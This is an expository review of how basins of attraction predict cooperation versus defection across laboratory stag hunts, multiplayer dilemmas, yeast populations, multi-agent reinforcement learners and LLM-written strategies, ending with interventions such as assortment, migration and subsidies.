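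The size of the basin predicted how people played at first, but not how they played in the end. In all four games, people gradually learned to cooperate up to a certain round and then defect. With experience, they first defected earlier. In the easy eight-round game, the most common round for the first defection became about one round earlier for every ten games played.

Thirty games were too few to show where this process ends, so Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each person and simulated up to 1,000 games. First-round cooperation stayed above 80% for a long time in the easy eight-round game, but fell below 10% in the other three, including the two with equal basins. When they switched simulated players from the easy payoffs to the difficult ones, cooperation fell below 10% in fewer than 50 games. Cooperation that looks stable in a laboratory session may therefore be declining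 slowly.

### Sixteen stag hunts at once

In a stag hunt played with a new partner each time, the threshold follows from the payoff table, without assumptions about which repeated-game strategies people use. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) first pooled eight earlier experiments with 970 people. People hunted stag more often when stag had a larger basin of attraction. But where that basin was between 10% and 50%, the share of people hunting stag in the eighth period ranged from 0% to 90%. Most of the earlier games also had similar basins, between a fifth and a third.

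They then ran an experiment with a wider range. Seventy students played 16 stag hunts side by side on one screen for 15 periods, with a new partner each period. Hunting stag together always paid 90, and hunting hare together always paid 60. The payoffs T and S varied. Here are eight of the 16 games:

| T | S | Threshold x* | Stag, period 1 | Stag, period 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 40 | 80% | 60% | 50% |
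| 65 | 10 | 67% | 44% | 10% |
| 65 | 30 | 55% | 56% | 36% |
| 45 | 20 | 47% | 59% | 40% |
| 65 | 40 | 44% | 73% | 84% |
| 25 | 10 | 43% | 63% | 57% |
| 45 | 30 | 40% | 74% | 80% |
| 25 | 40 | 24% | 84% | 97% |

The threshold gives the right direction of change in 13 of the 16 games. In the other three (the third, fourth and sixth rows of the table), stag hunting began 1 to 19 percentage points above the threshold but declined. It grew in every game where it started at least 28 points above. So in this experiment the population needed a margin beyond the calculated threshold, and stag hunting never recovered from a start below it.

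The averages combine four sessions, whose results sometimes differed. In the game with T = 25 and S = 10, an average of 57% hunted stag, but one session ended above 90% and another fell below 20%. A model with two basins would predict this kind of split for groups that start on different sides of a boundary, but four sessions per game are too few to locate that boundary.

Risk dominance alone would have ranked some of the games in the wrong order. At the end, only 40% hunted stag when T = 45 and S = 20, where hunting stag is risk-dominant, but 50% did when T = 85 and S = 40, where it is not.

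Dal Bó and colleagues also took two of the 16 games and had other groups play each one on its own. Stag hunting was more common in both than when all 16 games shared a screen. In the game with T = 65 and S = 20, where the threshold is 62%, it rose to high levels, compared with 20% on the shared screen. The basin cannot explain the difference, because the payoffs and the threshold were identical. On the shared screen, people were initially more likely to hunt stag in a game if the games around it favoured stag.

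Attitudes to risk do not seem to explain the results either. In some sessions, points raised a player's chance of winning a fixed prize, which should make people act as if they were neutral toward risk. They behaved almost the same as in the other sessions.

### The same threshold with different stakes

Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001), in *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, compared three games with the same threshold of 80%. In each game, hunting stag together paid 45 and hunting stag alone paid nothing. The payoffs for hunting hare differed, so choosing the wrong action cost more in some games than in others. Eight groups of eight people played each game for 75 periods. The percentages below come from Dal Bó and colleagues' pooled data, which include these games.

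| T | P | Advantage of stag when a share x hunts stag | Stag, period 1 | Stag, period 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 12 | 15(x − 0.8) | 75% | 71% |
| 40 | 20 | 25(x − 0.8) | 70% | 55% |
| 35 | 40 | 50(x − 0.8) | 53% | 31% |

(The percentages in the first row also include a later experiment with an equivalent game.)

Under the replicator equation, these games have identical basins, and a population that starts at the same point follows the same path in each game, but at a different speed. All three populations started with fewer than 80% playing stag and moved toward hare. The share playing stag fell least in the game where a wrong choice reduced a player's payoff the least. This fits the equation, so two populations in equally large basins can look very different after eight periods.

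The equation does not explain why people already chose differently in the first period. The games also differ in the gain from hunting stag together instead of hare together, which is 33 points in the first game and 5 in the last. Some people may have hunted stag in the first game because this gain was so large, but the threshold does not depend on it.

### Larger groups

In a group of more than two, a conditional cooperator depends on several partners cooperating. In the experiment by Boczoń and colleagues, each group member earned $9 more in a round when everyone cooperated than when everyone defected. Cooperating rather than defecting cost a player X, either $9 or $1, whatever the others did. The game continued after each round with probability 3/4, so three more rounds followed on average, in which full cooperation would earn each player 3 × $9 = $27 more than mutual defection. Cooperating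 in the first round is therefore worthwhile if the probability that all the others cooperate is at least X/$27.

If each of the N − 1 others cooperates independently with probability p, the threshold is

p* = (X/27)^(1/(N−1))

This is also the population threshold when groups form at random. The payoffs let the experimenters raise the group size and lower the cost at the same time, so that the threshold stayed the same. The results are from the last five of 20 games:

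| Group size | Cost X | Threshold | Cooperated in round 1 | Cooperated in later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9 | 33% | 50% | 45% |
| 4 | $1 | 33% | 79% | 41% |
| 4 | $9 | 69% | 4% | 1% |
| 10 | $1 | 69% | 36% | 19% |

Cooperation in later rounds was nearly the same in the first two rows, as expected from their equal thresholds. It was much lower where the threshold was 69%, although groups of ten cooperated more than groups of four. First-round cooperation was far higher when it cost only $1, even with the same threshold. Many people apparently try cooperating when it is cheap, whether or not they expect others to cooperate.

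The experiment also changed the group size halfway through some sessions, keeping the cost at $9. When groups grew from two to four, cooperation stayed high at first but fell to 17% by the last game. When groups shrank from four to two, first-round cooperation jumped from 18% to 60% at once and stayed there. A population model would not predict this jump, because 18% is below the new threshold of 33%. People seem to have treated the new rules as a fresh start, so the share of cooperators just before a change does not reliably predict where a human population starts after it.

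Communication had an even larger effect. In groups of four with a cost of $9, hardly anyone cooperated without it. When members could exchange messages before each game, at least 95% cooperated in the first round and about 80% in later rounds. The payoffs and the threshold were the same, but people no longer had to guess what the others would do. Messages had much less effect when the chance of another round was 1/2, which puts the threshold at 100%. Then 30% cooperated in the first round and 4% afterwards.

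Boczoń and colleagues also tried a game in which groups of four succeeded if at least two members cooperated. Each person would prefer to let two others do it. With these payoffs, defecting is the better choice whatever probability a player gives to each of the others cooperating, so Always Defect has a basin of 100%. These groups succeeded in 26% of rounds, compared with 36% for pairs in which both had to cooperate. Groups that needed all four members to cooperate never succeeded in the last five games, even though Always Defect had a smaller basin in that game. Once cooperation has little chance, basin size seems to be a poor guide to how often it fails.

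Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, compared cooperation in groups of two, three, four, six and nine players. They kept the payoffs for universal cooperation, universal defection and a lone defector the same in every group size, so the condition for cooperation to be an equilibrium did not change. Players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment in games that lasted a minute on average. Cooperation fell steadily with group size, from 57% of the time in pairs to 13% in groups of nine. It grew with experience in groups of two and three but not in larger ones.

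The basins correctly predict that larger groups cooperate less, but not how much they cooperate. In the simplest version of their game, the formula puts the basin of Always Defect at 0.2% for pairs, 12% for groups of four and 45% for groups of nine. Groups of four should therefore have cooperated easily, but they lost almost all cooperation within the first minute. The formula assumes that players respond to a defection within a tenth of a second. If they took three seconds, it would give 5%, 37% and 69%, which fits the results better. Estimates of basin size in real settings can thus depend heavily on how fast people are assumed to react.

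The same people played in groups of different sizes throughout a session, so the experiment shows how group size changes behaviour within one pool of people, but not how a population that always met in groups of nine would have evolved.

### Yeast

In all these experiments, people chose whether to begin by cooperating. With microbes, researchers can start many populations from different mixtures and follow each one. Sanchez and Gore (2013) did this with baker's yeast in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics Determines the Fate of Social Microbial Populations*.

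Yeast grows slowly on sucrose unless some cells make an enzyme that breaks it down into simpler sugars. Most of these sugars drift away and feed other cells, so the cells that make the enzyme are cooperators. Cells without the gene for the enzyme use no resources to make it and eat the sugars that the cooperators produce.

Sanchez and Gore tracked hundreds of populations, with different densities and shares of cooperators, for 50 to 100 generations. Large populations with enough cooperators survived and settled at a mixture of the two types. Small populations died out, even though their share of cooperators kept rising. Cooperators keep a little of the sugar they release, which gives them an advantage when cells are sparse, but there were too few cells to produce enough sugar to sustain the population.

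Predicting the outcome therefore requires both the population's density and its share of cooperators. The boundary is a curve in the plane of these two variables, much as the boundary in the climate model with changing risk and cost was a surface in three dimensions. The cheating cells barely reduced the density of the populations that survived but made them less able to recover from a disturbance, so a population can look healthy while being closer to collapse.

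This yeast experiment is the most direct evidence here that the starting state decides between two outcomes, because the researchers varied that state and tracked how the populations changed. It is an imperfect model of the stag hunt, since the bad outcome was extinction rather than a surviving population of defectors, and the good outcome still included cheats. Yeast cells also inherit their strategy, so the boundary between the outcomes doesn't show how quickly people change their minds or what they learn from each other.

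## Which equilibrium artificial agents reach

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards, and comes to take the actions with higher rewards more often. When several programs learn at once, the reward for an action depends on what the others currently do, just as an individual's payoff in an evolving population depends on what the other members do.

The programmer sets the starting state of such programs before training, usually to random numbers, and also chooses the learning rule. This removes one difficulty with basin volume, because the programmer knows the distribution of starting values, whereas nobody knows the distribution from which a society's first customs came. If learning itself involves no chance, the probability of reaching an outcome is the volume of its basin under that distribution of starting values.

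### Exploration and the threshold

Many of the agents below use Q-learning. A Q-learning agent keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of the long-run payoff from each action. It normally takes the action with the highest Q-value, but with probability ε it picks an action at random, so that it keeps learning about every action. With two actions, it therefore takes the one with the lower Q-value with probability ε/2.

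This exploration can remove an equilibrium. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) considers a Q-learner that plays a one-shot game against a copy of itself. Its payoff formulas imply that cooperation is stable only if a partner who explores at rate ε still cooperates more often than the threshold x*, which requires 1 − ε/2 > x*. In the stag hunt with a threshold of two thirds, this holds for any ε below 67%. If T rises from 3 to 3.9, the threshold rises to 95%, and exploring 10% of the time is enough to make cooperation unstable.

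### Two learners with one round of memory

Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, calculated basins for two agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent remembers only whether both players cooperated in the previous round, so there are four strategies:

| Strategy | After mutual cooperation | After anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | defects | defects |
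| Grim Trigger | cooperates | defects |
| Anti-Grim Trigger | defects | cooperates |
| Always Cooperate | cooperates | cooperates |

With only one round of memory, Grim Trigger does not defect forever. Two such players resume cooperating if exploration happens to make both cooperate in the same round.

Always Defect is an equilibrium at every discount factor δ, but Grim Trigger is one only within a range. If T = 1, R = 0.7, P = 0.2 and S = 0, and the agents explore 5% of the time, that range is about 0.40 to 0.99 by the formulas of Martucci and colleagues. Without exploration, the lower limit would be (T − R)/(T − P), the same as for Tit-for-Tat. Above the upper limit, an agent facing Grim Trigger does better by cooperating even after a defection, because mutual cooperation then resumes the next time the partner cooperates at random. Grim Trigger is therefore no longer the best response to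 itself, which leaves only Always Defect.

The agents learn in long batches. During a batch, each agent keeps its strategy fixed and learns what every action is worth against its partner's current strategy. Between batches, it moves the values that guide its behaviour a fraction α of the way toward the values it has just learned. With α = 1, it switches immediately to its best response. Programmers often choose a small α to keep training stable. Each agent also skips an update with some probability λ, so that the two agents do not always update together.

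With α = 1, the basin of Grim Trigger is one quarter. There are 16 possible pairs of starting strategies, and random starting values make each equally likely. Grim Trigger is the best response only to itself, and Always Defect is the best response to the other three strategies. If both agents start with Grim Trigger, they keep it. If exactly one does, as in six of the pairs, they end with Grim Trigger half the time. The other nine pairs lead to Always Defect. This gives (1 + 6 × ½)/16 = 1/4.

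When α is below 1, an agent can change one of its two decisions before the other, which opens new paths between strategies. Martucci and colleagues prove that the basin of Grim Trigger is then between 1/16 and 3/4 at every α and λ. The lower bound holds because only the pair that starts at Grim Trigger is certain to end there. The upper bound holds because in four of the 16 pairs neither agent cooperates after mutual cooperation, and neither ever has a reason to start doing so, so at most 12 pairs can reach Grim Trigger.

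### Why slower updating favours one side

Suppose one agent starts with Always Defect and the other with Grim Trigger. Each would do better by switching to the other's strategy. If the defector switches first, both play Grim Trigger from then on, and if its partner switches first, both defect. With α = 1, each outcome has a probability of one half.

With a small α, each agent's values change gradually, and the agent switches when the two actions become equal in value. Consider the values after mutual cooperation. The defector starts with a difference of x in favour of defecting, and learning pulls it toward a difference of a in favour of cooperating. Its partner starts with a difference of y in favour of cooperating and moves toward a difference of d in favour of defecting. Both cover the same fraction of the remaining distance at each update, so the defector switches first if x/a is smaller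 than y/d. If x and y are equally likely to take any value up to the same maximum, the probability of this is

a/(2d) if a is smaller than d, and 1 − d/(2a) if it is larger

The equilibrium with the larger value difference therefore attracts more than half of the starting points. With α = 1 the sizes of a and d do not matter, because an agent switches as soon as it learns which action is better. The table shows the chance of ending with Grim Trigger from this start when updating is very slow and the agents explore 5% of the time:

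| Discount factor δ | R = 0.7, P = 0.2 | R = 0.8, P = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35% | 6% |
| 0.75 | 89% | 52% |
| 0.95 | 98% | 90% |

With α = 1, the figure is 50% in every cell. Slow updating makes cooperation much less likely in the top row and much more likely in the bottom row, although the equilibria are the same for every α.

The 35% in the table assumes that all differences between the two values are equally likely. If the programmer instead spreads the values themselves evenly, small differences are more common and the figure rises to 39%.

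Martucci and colleagues have bounds but no exact formula for the whole basin of Grim Trigger. With R = 0.8 and P = 0.5, very slow updating, very patient agents and almost no exploration, the basin is between 34% and 69%, compared with 25% for α = 1.

They checked these results by simulating 2,000 runs for each combination of α, λ, δ and ε. With α = 1, the basin was one quarter, as predicted. With α = 0.01, it always fell within the calculated bounds, and in one setting it reached about 60%, almost 150% larger than the quarter. The formula for the mixed start remained a good approximation for α up to about one half. The probability λ of skipping an update had a visible effect only at intermediate α. These simulations used exact values instead of estimates from a limited number of rounds, so they do not show how errors in learning would change the basins.

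Agents that reach Grim Trigger also cooperate less than the word "cooperative" suggests, because they never stop exploring. With ε = 5%, each agent deviates from its strategy in 2.5% of rounds, which ends mutual cooperation after about 20 rounds on average. Cooperation resumes only when both agents cooperate by chance in the same round, which takes about 1,600 rounds. Two Grim Trigger players therefore cooperate with each other in only 1.25% of rounds, compared with 0.06% for two Always Defect players. The basin gives the probability that agents learn a strategy, but not how much they cooperate afterwards.

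### Learners that never settle

Errors in learning can also help cooperation. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023) studies a similar repeated prisoner's dilemma in which agents remember both moves of the previous round. Agents that learned from small batches, and so had noisy estimates, reached cooperative outcomes about twice as often as agents without this noise.

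If agents also update their values in every round at a fixed rate, they never settle permanently in one equilibrium. A run of unlucky rounds can reverse the order of two values and move the agents to another equilibrium. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, therefore measure how much time the agents spend in each equilibrium, as the models of rare mistakes do, instead of the size of its basin of attraction.

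In their model, an agent remembers both moves of the previous round and can learn win-stay-lose-shift, which returns to cooperation two rounds after an accidental defection. Meylahn and Schäfer predict that the agents spend more time with the strategy whose values are harder to reverse. Leaving exploration aside, an agent that defects once against win-stay-lose-shift gains T − R now and loses R − P in the next round, so its net loss is δ(R − P) − (T − R). An agent that cooperates once against Always Defect loses P − S. Win-stay-lose-shift should therefore dominate if

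δ(R − P) − (T − R) > P − S

With T = 5, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0, win-stay-lose-shift is an equilibrium when δ is above 1/3, but it is predicted to dominate only when δ is above 2/3, or above 0.85 if the agents explore 10% of the time. With the textbook value R = 3, no δ below 1 is enough.

Meylahn and Schäfer tested the prediction on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, with ten runs of 200 million rounds for each. The prediction's macro F1, a measure of accuracy on which always predicting the same outcome scores at most 0.5, was between 0.85 and 0.95. This is a strong result for a rule that leaves out how much the estimates fluctuate in each equilibrium.

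In a long enough run, the time share does not depend on the starting values. But at low rates of learning and exploration, runs with different starting values still differed after 200 million rounds, so Meylahn and Schäfer limited their main tests to rates of 10% or more. For slower learners, the basin of attraction they start in still matters over any realistic period.

Agents that learn independently and keep exploring can settle on a worse equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes a game with one equilibrium worth 4 and another worth 3 that is more robust to a partner's mistakes. These agents settle on the one worth 3, and more data, a larger neural network or a better learning rate would not change this. Reaching the better equilibrium takes a deliberate bias in how the agents learn, such as starting them with inflated estimates or making them give less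 weight to bad results that their partner's exploration may have caused.

### Agents that anticipate each other's learning

Another such bias makes each agent consider how its behaviour affects what its partner learns, which favours cooperation in the stag hunt. Suppose two agents each cooperate 60% of the time, below the threshold of two thirds. An agent that raises its own rate by one percentage point immediately loses 0.002, but its partner now has slightly more reason to cooperate. If the partner changes its rate by 0.05 times the payoff it would gain per unit of change, it will cooperate 0.15 percentage points more than it otherwise would. This raises the first agent's payoff by 0.0042, more than twice what it lost. Two agents that both make this calculation raise their rates and can cross the threshold.

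*Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with an existing algorithm, Meta-MAPG. The algorithm starts from the policy gradient, a standard method that moves an agent's behaviour in whatever direction currently raises its own payoff. It adds two corrections, one for the agent's effect on its own later learning and one for its effect on its partner's learning.

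Pairs of agents played a stag hunt starting from a 21 × 21 grid of cooperation rates. The cooperative basin covered 27.0% of the grid with the plain policy gradient and 42.6% with Meta-MAPG. Meta-MAPG moved 72 of the 441 starting points into the cooperative basin and none out of it, and the points it moved lay along the boundary between the two basins.

To find out which correction was responsible, they ran each version from the same 100 random starts. The table gives the share of runs that ended in cooperation, with 95% confidence intervals:

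| Learning rule | Stag hunt | Repeated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 27% (19–36) | 8% (4–15) |
| With the correction for own learning | 27% (19–36) | 8% (4–15) |
| With the correction for the partner's learning | 42% (33–52) | 32% (24–42) |
| With both (Meta-MAPG) | 42% (33–52) | 37% (28–47) |

The correction for the partner's learning produces essentially all of the effect. The intervals in the stag hunt overlap slightly, so the 100 runs alone would be modest evidence, but the grid, which doesn't rely on random starts, shows the same difference. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the two rules that include this correction are clearly ahead of the two that don't. The difference between 32% and 37% could easily be due to chance.

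Shcherbinin and colleagues found that the basin grew steadily with the strength of the correction, from 29.8% with none to 62.8% at the strongest setting they tried. Meta-MAPG's larger steps do not explain its gain, because the plain policy gradient's basin stayed at 27.2% when given steps of the same size. The designer of the agents can therefore largely control the basin's size without changing the game.

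The correction does not vanish at an equilibrium, so agents that keep using it may settle slightly away from the equilibrium of the original game. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore propose fading it out once the agents are in the cooperative basin, and they prove that ordinary learning then brings the agents to the cooperative equilibrium. In 80 stag hunt runs, 42.5% ended in cooperation with fading, 41.25% with a constant correction and 31.25% with none.

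All of these agents had only a few parameters. Shcherbinin and colleagues also trained neural networks on five harder tasks, with 25 runs for each learning rule, and found little benefit. In a cooking game that two players can only complete together, agents with the partner correction had the highest average score, 4.8, compared with 3.1 for the plain method and 2.7 for full Meta-MAPG. But the median score was zero for every rule, and a single run that scored 117 produced nearly all of the 4.8 average. The version that removed the correction after a fixed time never learned the task. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, every neural network ended up defecting. The other three tasks showed no clear differences. The enlarged basin is therefore well supported in small games, but there is no good evidence yet that it extends to neural networks.

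### Strategies written by language models

Researchers can also have large language models write strategies for a repeated game, then let a population of these strategies evolve. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote strategies for a 1,000-round prisoner's dilemma with the textbook payoffs. The instructions asked for an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude, and each model wrote 25 strategies for each attitude. The instructions came in three styles: a direct request, a request followed by self-criticism and rewriting, and a story that avoided the language of game theory.

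A population consists of 12 players, each with one of the three attitudes. For every match, each player draws a strategy with their attitude. All players play each other, and the population then evolves as in the model of Nowak and colleagues, with payoffs as fitness, until only one attitude is left. If payoffs made no difference, each attitude's probability of being the one left would equal its starting share.

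Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each condition was run 500 times instead of the original 100, which cut the standard error from about 5 percentage points to about 2. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over, as a range from the lowest to the highest result across combinations of model and instruction. In the runs with noise, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

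| Aggressive, cooperative and neutral players at the start | If payoffs made no difference | Willis and colleagues, 6 combinations | Zúñiga Bolívar, 12 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 33% | 4–19% | 2–27% |
| 4, 4, 4, with noise | 33% | 15–37% | 14–40% |
| 8, 2, 2 | 67% | 35–66% | 12–65% |
| 8, 2, 2, with noise | 67% | 41–63% | 52–77% |

Without noise, aggression did worse than its starting share in every combination. From the even start, cooperative was the most common winner in 10 of the 12 combinations that Zúñiga Bolívar tested, and neutral was narrowly the most common in the other two. This count understates how well cooperation did, because neutral and cooperative strategies behave almost identically. Together they won between 73% and 98% of the runs from the even start, although they also made up two thirds of that starting population.

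These percentages measure how often chance led each of two starting mixtures to a given outcome. They are not basin volumes, because the experiments did not sample the full range of possible starting mixtures.

The two measures can differ widely, as they do for ChatGPT-4o's strategies from the direct request. Aggressive players earned 1.81 per round against each other. Cooperative and neutral players earned 1.55 against aggressive players but about 3 among themselves. Aggression and cooperation are therefore both stable. With these payoffs, a large population becomes aggressive only if cooperative and neutral players together start as less than about a quarter of it. If all starting mixtures of the three attitudes are equally likely, the basin of aggression covers about 6% of them and that of the other two covers about 94%.

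In the experiment, however, aggression won 14% of the runs from the even start and 66% of those that began with eight aggressive players. At the second starting point, players of all three attitudes earn almost the same, about 1.94 per round. One reason is that a cooperative player cannot play against itself, so it has fewer cooperative partners in a group of 12 than it would in a large population. With payoffs this close, the outcome depends on chance, and aggression wins about two thirds of the time. A large population with the same mixture would end up cooperating, because one third of its members are not aggressive and a quarter is enough for cooperation to win.

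In 9 of the 12 combinations that Zúñiga Bolívar tested, cooperative strategies earned more than aggressive ones against both attitudes. These combinations have only one basin of attraction, so a large population of the two attitudes would become cooperative from any mixed start. In these nine combinations, aggression still won 12% to 62% of the noiseless runs that began with eight aggressive players. A small population can lose its few cooperative members by chance, and the experiment has no mutations to bring them back.

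Researchers could estimate something like a basin volume for 12 players by running the process from all 91 possible mixtures of the three attitudes and averaging the results. They would still need to check how the winners behave. For example, after self-criticism, Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies earned 2.43 per round against each other, which is closer to the 3 earned under mutual cooperation than to the 1 earned under mutual defection.

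The results also depend on which strategies the models wrote. Zúñiga Bolívar used a single set of 75 strategies for each combination, and repeating runs with the same set does not measure how much the results would differ with another. The models converted their own strategies into computer code, so differences between models may partly reflect programming skill. Zúñiga Bolívar also cites a later study by Willis and others with hundreds of agents, in which newer models made collective outcomes worse. The two studies differ in both population size and how successful strategies spread, and Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open which of these explains the disagreement.

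## Moving a population from one basin to the other

There are two ways to get a defecting population to cooperate. A lasting change in who meets whom can move the boundary between the basins until the population is in the cooperative basin. A temporary push, such as a subsidy, can carry the population across the original boundary, after which the push can end. In the stag hunt with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, the original boundary is at two thirds cooperators.

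### Meeting one's own kind

Suppose players sort themselves as in Skyrms's account of fair division, meeting their own kind with probability r and a random member of the population otherwise. A cooperator now earns 4r + (1 − r)4x on average and a defector earns 2r + (1 − r)(2 + x), so cooperating has an advantage of

2r + (1 − r)(3x − 2)

which is zero at

x* = 2(1 − 2r) / [3(1 − r)]

| Extra chance of meeting one's own kind (r) | Threshold x* |
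|---|---|
| 0 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 59% |
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 38% |
| 0.4 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0% |

At r = 0.2 the two basins are the same size. At r = 0.5 a lone cooperator earns 4 half of the time, for an average of 2, which is what defectors earn. Cooperation then spreads from any positive share, so universal defection no longer has a basin.

Defectors have no reason to seek out each other, because they earn 3 from a cooperator and only 2 from another defector. This matters little near universal defection, where defectors meet almost only defectors anyway. It is enough for cooperators to find each other, but if 1% of the population cooperates, they must meet each other about 50 times as often as they would by chance.

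### Networks and groups

People on a network meet the same few neighbours, and clusters of cooperators can form. *Coevolutionary dynamics of feedback-evolving games in structured populations* (Wang, Chen and Szolnoki, 2025) uses a version of the replicator equation in which everyone has k neighbours and each offspring replaces a neighbour of its parent. The network adds (R + S − T − P)/(k − 2) to the advantage of cooperating. In the stag hunt this term is −1/(k − 2), so the threshold rises to [2 + 1/(k − 2)]/3. The table also includes Tit-for-Tat against Always Defect at δ = 0.75, where the term is positive.

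| Neighbours | Threshold, stag hunt | Threshold, Tit-for-Tat |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 83% | 0% |
| 6 | 75% | 5% |
| 10 | 71% | 12.5% |
| Everyone | 67% | 20% |

Having few neighbours therefore helps the risk-dominant strategy, as it did when 30 stag hunters stood in a circle. In the stag hunt, cooperation has no basin when each player has three neighbours. The equation is an approximation for weak selection, and other rules about who replaces whom could change the extra term.

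Wang, Chen and Szolnoki's model adds a shared environment, which cooperators repair and defectors degrade. They followed a million random starting states for each number of neighbours. In one version, the game in a healthy environment is a stag hunt with T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. More neighbours enlarged the basin of the good outcome when R was 3.9 and shrank it when R was 4.9. This agrees with the formula, because defection is risk-dominant at R = 3.9 and cooperation is risk-dominant at R = 4.9.

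In another version, cooperating always gives the higher payoff if the environment is in the better half of its range, and defecting always does if it is in the worse half. Having fewer neighbours then only makes strategies change faster. If strategies change very fast, the starting environment determines the outcome, and half of the starting states lead to the good one. If strategies change very slowly, the starting share of cooperators determines the outcome, and the good basin covers θ/(1 + θ) of the starting states, where θ is the ratio of cooperators' repair rate to defectors' damage rate. That is two thirds for θ = 2 and one third for θ = 0.5. This probably explains why more neighbours enlarged the good basin at high θ and shrank it at low θ.

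Larger groups can also move the boundary. In Chen, Wu and Guan (2025), in *Higher-order evolutionary dynamics with game transitions*, some interactions involve two people and others three. Helping costs 0.1, and the benefits from a group fall by an amount e if fewer than two of its members cooperate. In a pair, your cooperation prevents this loss only if your partner cooperates, so the threshold is 0.1/e. In a group of three, it does so only if exactly one of the other two cooperates. For e = 0.2 and a setting in which cooperators do slightly better than defectors in such mixed groups, their equation gives:

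| Share of interactions in groups of three | Threshold | Stable cooperative share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% |
| Half | 25% | 100% |
| All | 15% | 85% |

Groups of three make cooperation easier to start, but they also let a free rider benefit from two cooperators. If cooperators do worse than defectors by the same small amount in every mixed group, the threshold stays at 50% and the stable share falls until it meets the threshold. The cooperative outcome disappears when every group has three members.

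### Islands

The Schweitzer and Behera model of the four-round prisoner's dilemma divides the population among several islands. Players meet only others on their own island, and after every generation a fraction m of each island's players moves to the other islands. An isolated island needs 20% Tit-for-Tat players to end up cooperating.

In one run, five islands started with 30%, 25%, 18%, 15% and 10% Tit-for-Tat. Without migration, the first two ended up cooperating and the other three defecting. With a migration rate of m = 8%, all five cooperated, and with m = 20%, all five defected. The average starting share was 19.6%, just below the threshold, so a fully mixed population would have defected too. Moderate migration works because the first two islands have time to fill up with cooperators before many of them leave, whereas heavy migration dilutes the cooperators before they can take over.

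Schweitzer and Behera also started with Tit-for-Tat on only one of six islands. Cooperation could spread to all six if at least 32% of that island's population, or about 5% of the total, began with Tit-for-Tat. At that minimum, the migration rate had to be almost exactly 7%. Starting with 40% widened the workable range to 7–9.5%, and 100% widened it to 7–15.5%. With eight islands, cooperation could not spread to the others even when everyone on the first island began with Tit-for-Tat.

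Migration favours cooperation here because the threshold share of cooperators is low. In the stag hunt, however, migration spreads defection more easily. Suppose only defectors move to a cooperating island, replacing a fraction m of its members per unit of time. Under the replicator equation, cooperation there collapses once m exceeds 1/12. A defecting island that receives only cooperators switches to cooperation once m exceeds 1/3.

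### A temporary subsidy

Suppose a government pays every cooperator s on top of the payoffs in the stag hunt. Cooperators earn 4x + s and defectors 2 + x, so the threshold falls to

x* = (2 − s)/3

A subsidy of 1 lowers the threshold to one third. This is enough for a population with 40% cooperators, but one with 10% needs a subsidy above 1.7. Once cooperators make up more than two thirds of the population, they earn more than defectors without the subsidy, and the government can stop paying it.

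A larger subsidy can be cheaper overall, because the population needs it for a shorter time. For a population that starts with 10% cooperators, the replicator equation gives:

| Subsidy | Time until two thirds cooperate | Total cost per member of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 or less | never | – |
| 1.8 | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

If the government stops spending when 60% cooperate, cooperation falls again and the money is wasted. In practice it should continue until well over two thirds cooperate, because cooperation in the laboratory stag hunts sometimes declined even when it started above the calculated threshold.

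The effect of a subsidy also depends on what it rewards. If the government pays an extra g only when both players cooperate, the threshold becomes 2/(3 + g), which never reaches zero, and a population with 10% cooperators needs a g of more than 17. If the government instead pays g to cooperators who meet a defector, the threshold is (2 − g)/(3 − g), and a g of 1.9 is enough. The first subsidy has to be much larger because cooperators seldom meet each other when they are rare, so they seldom collect it.

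Calculating these sums requires the government to know the payoffs. In *Equilibrium Selection in Replicator Equations Using Adaptive-Gain Control*, Zino, Ye and colleagues (2024) designed a scheme that needs only limited information about the game, because it adjusts one of the four payoffs in response to the population's behaviour. They note that a policymaker may be unable to afford a permanent intervention and may need one that lasts only through the transition.

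A temporary subsidy can produce lasting cooperation only if the game already has a cooperative equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, a subsidy above 2 makes cooperation spread, but once the subsidy ends, cooperation declines from any mixture of cooperators and defectors. Zino and colleagues prove that their scheme can stabilise cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma only by raising one particular payoff. That payoff has to be R, the reward for mutual cooperation, because full cooperation is stable only if R exceeds T.

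A government with a small budget might pay only some people to change their behaviour. In *Targeted incentives for social tipping in heterogeneous networked populations*, Mittal, González-Novo López and colleagues (2025) looked for the cheapest way to get 90% of 1,000 simulated people to adopt a new behaviour. These people differ in how much they like the new behaviour, and their neighbours influence them. If the payer knows only people's preferences, it is cheapest to pay those already most inclined to change. If the payer knows only the network, the best targets are the most connected people when resistance is strong and the least connected when people are open to change.

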